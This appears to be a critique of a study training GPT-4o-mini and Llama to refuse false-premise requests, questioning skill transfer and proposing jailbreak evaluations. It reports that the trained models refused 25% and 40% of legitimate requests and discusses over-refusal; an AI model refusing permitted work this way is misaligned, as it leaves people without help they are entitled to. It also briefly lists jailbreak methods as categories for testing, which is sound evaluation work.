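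The skill that transferred may be quite narrow. Every test request had the same logical flaw of treating two names for one thing as if they referred to different things. The models could have learned to look for that flaw without getting better at checking other premises. The test also does not show whether the models would continue to refuse if someone tried to persuade them, because nobody argued with them after they refused.

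After training, the models refused some requests that they should have carried out. The researchers wrote 20 such requests, based on real drug recalls, cancelled events and government announcements. The trained GPT-4o-mini completed 15 and Llama 12, so they refused 25% and 40%. The paper concludes that training did not cause over-refusal, partly because the models explained their refusals. But it also says that the trained models refused more often than the originals, and an explanation does not complete the task. With only 20 requests, the true rates could be much lower or higher.

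These refusals resemble safety refusals but have a different basis. The model should refuse to write the drug letter because its premise is false, whereas it should refuse a request for weapon instructions because they are dangerous, even if every statement in the request is true. Training on requests with false premises could make a model more willing to refuse without making it better at recognising danger. The ten benchmarks the researchers ran after training cover general ability and medical knowledge, not resistance to jailbreaks.

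Researchers could fill this gap by running jailbreak tests on the models from any of these experiments. They should group the attacks by method, since training on factual pressure might reduce compliance when a user invents credentials or argues that a request is justified, but have no effect on ciphers or optimised strings. The tests would also need harmless requests with true explanations, such as a nurse asking what dose is dangerous to avoid giving it. A model that refused both the attacker and the nurse would have learned to distrust users, so its lower attack success rate would overstate how much its judgement had improved.
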